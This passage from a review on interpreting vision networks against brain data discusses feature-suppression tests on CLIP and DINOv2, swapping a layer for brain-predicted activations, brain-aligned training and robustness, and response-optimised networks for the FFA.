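A second set of tests on DINOv2 used a classifier that labels each part of a scene. Suppressing a sand feature everywhere in an image changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other areas largely unchanged. Another feature had been named "car" based on pictures that strongly activate it, but suppressing it also removed a van, so the name was probably too narrow.

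The specificity of the changes is good evidence that these features affect the output. A general disturbance of the layer would be unlikely to change the output from a blue jay to a similar bird that differs mainly in colour. However, Stevens and colleagues report selected examples found by manual exploration. They don't give a success rate over many images or compare the edits with random ones, so their results don't show how often suppressing a feature has the expected effect.

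The tests also give only limited evidence about CLIP's own behaviour, because the researchers trained the bird classifier themselves, as a linear readout from CLIP's final layer. They trained the scene classifier on DINOv2 in the same way. The blue-feather edit shows that the feature affects a new bird classifier built on CLIP, but CLIP might rely on the feature less when it matches captions.

The same procedure could test the matches between features and voxels that Mao and colleagues reported. A researcher could suppress the CLIP feature most similar to an FFA voxel and measure how CLIP's matching of photographs to captions changes. Equally active features that are not similar to any voxel would be a useful control. If suppressing them had the same effect, similarity to the brain would not help predict which features the network uses.

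### Putting brain data in place of a layer

Another intervention replaces a whole layer. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, examine the only two studies they knew of that compared networks with brains by intervening, rather than just measuring similarity. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) intervened on the brain, using a network to create images that drove chosen neurons in monkey V4. Sexton and Love (2022) intervened on the network instead.

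Sexton and Love fitted a linear map from brain activity to a layer's activations. For each image, they replaced the layer's activations with those predicted from brain activity and ran the later layers to get a label. If the network still classified the image correctly, the brain activity must have supplied information that the later layers could use.

The swap is a functional version of reverse predictivity. If brain activity predicts 50 of a layer's 1,000 units perfectly and the other 950 not at all, the reverse score is 5%. After the swap, the network will still classify images as well as before if its labels depend only on those 50 units, but it will fail if they depend on the other 950. The swap tests whether the part of the layer that matches the brain is enough for the task, which a similarity score cannot show.

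Every area of the ventral stream corresponded best to late layers, a departure from the usual pattern in which early areas match early layers. Sexton and Love concluded that even early areas carry information about object categories, probably because later areas send signals back to them. The task may also favour late layers. To replace a late layer, the map mainly needs to recover the object's category, but to replace an early layer it also needs to recover fine visual detail that fMRI may not capture.

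Grujičić and Illari regard the swap as an improvement because it tests whether the shared information matters for the task. They object that linear mapping alone constructs an artificial neuron from a network's units, and that the information in this neuron may be irrelevant to how the network recognises objects. They still don't think either study has explained the mechanism of object recognition. The two studies assign the same functions to different places, since Bashivan and colleagues kept the usual match between V4 and a particular stage of the network.

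The swap also does not show which features produce the network's labels. A successful replacement from the FFA would show that the layer's FFA-related part can support some labels, but not that this part consists of a face feature or that the network would fail without it.

### Training networks towards brain data

Researchers can also use brain data to change a network's weights. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained simultaneously to classify images and to align their representations with fMRI responses from the NSD. Each network's training used responses from one of seven areas along the human ventral stream.

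The aligned networks resisted adversarial images better, and alignment with later areas helped more than alignment with V1. Networks aligned with random signals, or with brain responses to the wrong images, did not show the same improvement. The benefit therefore depends on pairing each image with its own brain response, and can't be a general effect of adding a second objective or noise.

Shao and colleagues asked whether the aligned networks are more robust because they rely on different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry an image's coarse structure, and high frequencies carry its fine detail. Earlier work had found that human object recognition depends mainly on a narrow middle band, called the "human channel". To find which bands each network relied on, the researchers generated small image changes that altered the network's labels and measured the frequencies in those changes.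 Networks that relied more on the human channel had gained more robustness, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation for reliance on very low frequencies was 0.87.

They then tested the explanation by training new networks without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept one band intact and scrambled the rest. The networks did come to rely more on the intended band, but the outcome was very different from what the correlations suggested:

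- Greater reliance on the human channel made networks less robust, and a stronger bias made them worse.
- Greater reliance on low frequencies gave modest gains, although it shifted the networks' reliance much more than brain alignment had.
- Combining the two biases also made networks less robust than the baseline.

The property with the 0.98 correlation thus reduced robustness when the researchers produced it directly. They conclude that the change in spatial frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. However, they biased entire networks through the training images, whereas neurons within a single brain area prefer many different frequencies. The same change might have a different effect if it applied only to some units.

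This research provides causal evidence about the effects of training on brain data. It does not show what a network encoded before this training, because alignment changes the weights. If a network has a face feature after alignment with the FFA, the original network may have had a weaker one or none. To interpret the original network, a researcher has to leave its weights unchanged and intervene on its activations.

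### Prediction as a first check

Khosla and Wehbe used brain data even more directly, by training networks from scratch to predict responses in the FFA, the EBA, the visual word form area and a scene region. Such networks are called response-optimised, and GNet is an earlier example for V1 to V4. Khosla and Wehbe's networks reached about 65% of the noise ceiling on held-out images, roughly the same as a network trained on ImageNet.

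They say prediction is "only used to validate" their networks, and they draw their conclusions from further tests. In the first test, they ran a separate collection of photographs through each network and compared the image regions that activated each model voxel with outlines of labelled objects, parts and textures. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Voxels in the FFA network matched heads best, with a median score of 0.125.

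The researchers counted a score above 0.04 as a match and described this threshold as stringent. For two regions of equal size, however, a score of 0.04 means they share less than 8% of their area, and 0.125 means they share about 22%. Networks with random weights also passed the threshold for sky, grass and road, probably because of simple cues such as colour. Passing the threshold therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned a concept. The FFA network's consistent preference for heads is more convincing.

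In the second test, the researchers removed every image labelled as containing a person from the training data and retrained the FFA network. Its median score for heads fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, but 1,935 voxels still matched heads best, compared with 2,192 before. The retrained network also predicted the FFA's responses to held-out images of people slightly better than its responses to other images. Images generated to maximise the network's predicted responses contained concentric circles. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that the FFA responds to visual patterns that are typical of faces but also occur elsewhere.

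A network can therefore predict the FFA's responses to faces without having seen labelled images of people in training. This is a reason not to infer from such predictions that a network's features developed for faces or respond only to faces. The result is weaker evidence about networks trained on ordinary labels, because the FFA responses came from people with a lifetime of experience with faces. Training on those responses could have made the network sensitive to patterns that training on object labels would not have.

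In the third test, a linear classifier had to identify 20 people from the predicted responses to photographs of their faces. It was 85% accurate with the FFA network, 79% to 80% with the networks for the other areas, and 78% with features from the ImageNet network. A network trained to recognise faces reached 96%. The FFA network's advantage fits the area's supposed function, although networks for areas that specialise in other things achieved most of the same accuracy. Because the classifier is a probe, it shows that identity can be read from the predicted responses, but not that the FFA uses it.

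Researchers could apply the first and third tests to CLIP or DINOv3 without retraining them. Neither test changes a trained network's activations, so a claim that CLIP relies on a face feature would need a further experiment, such as suppressing the feature and measuring how well CLIP then matches photographs of people with their captions.
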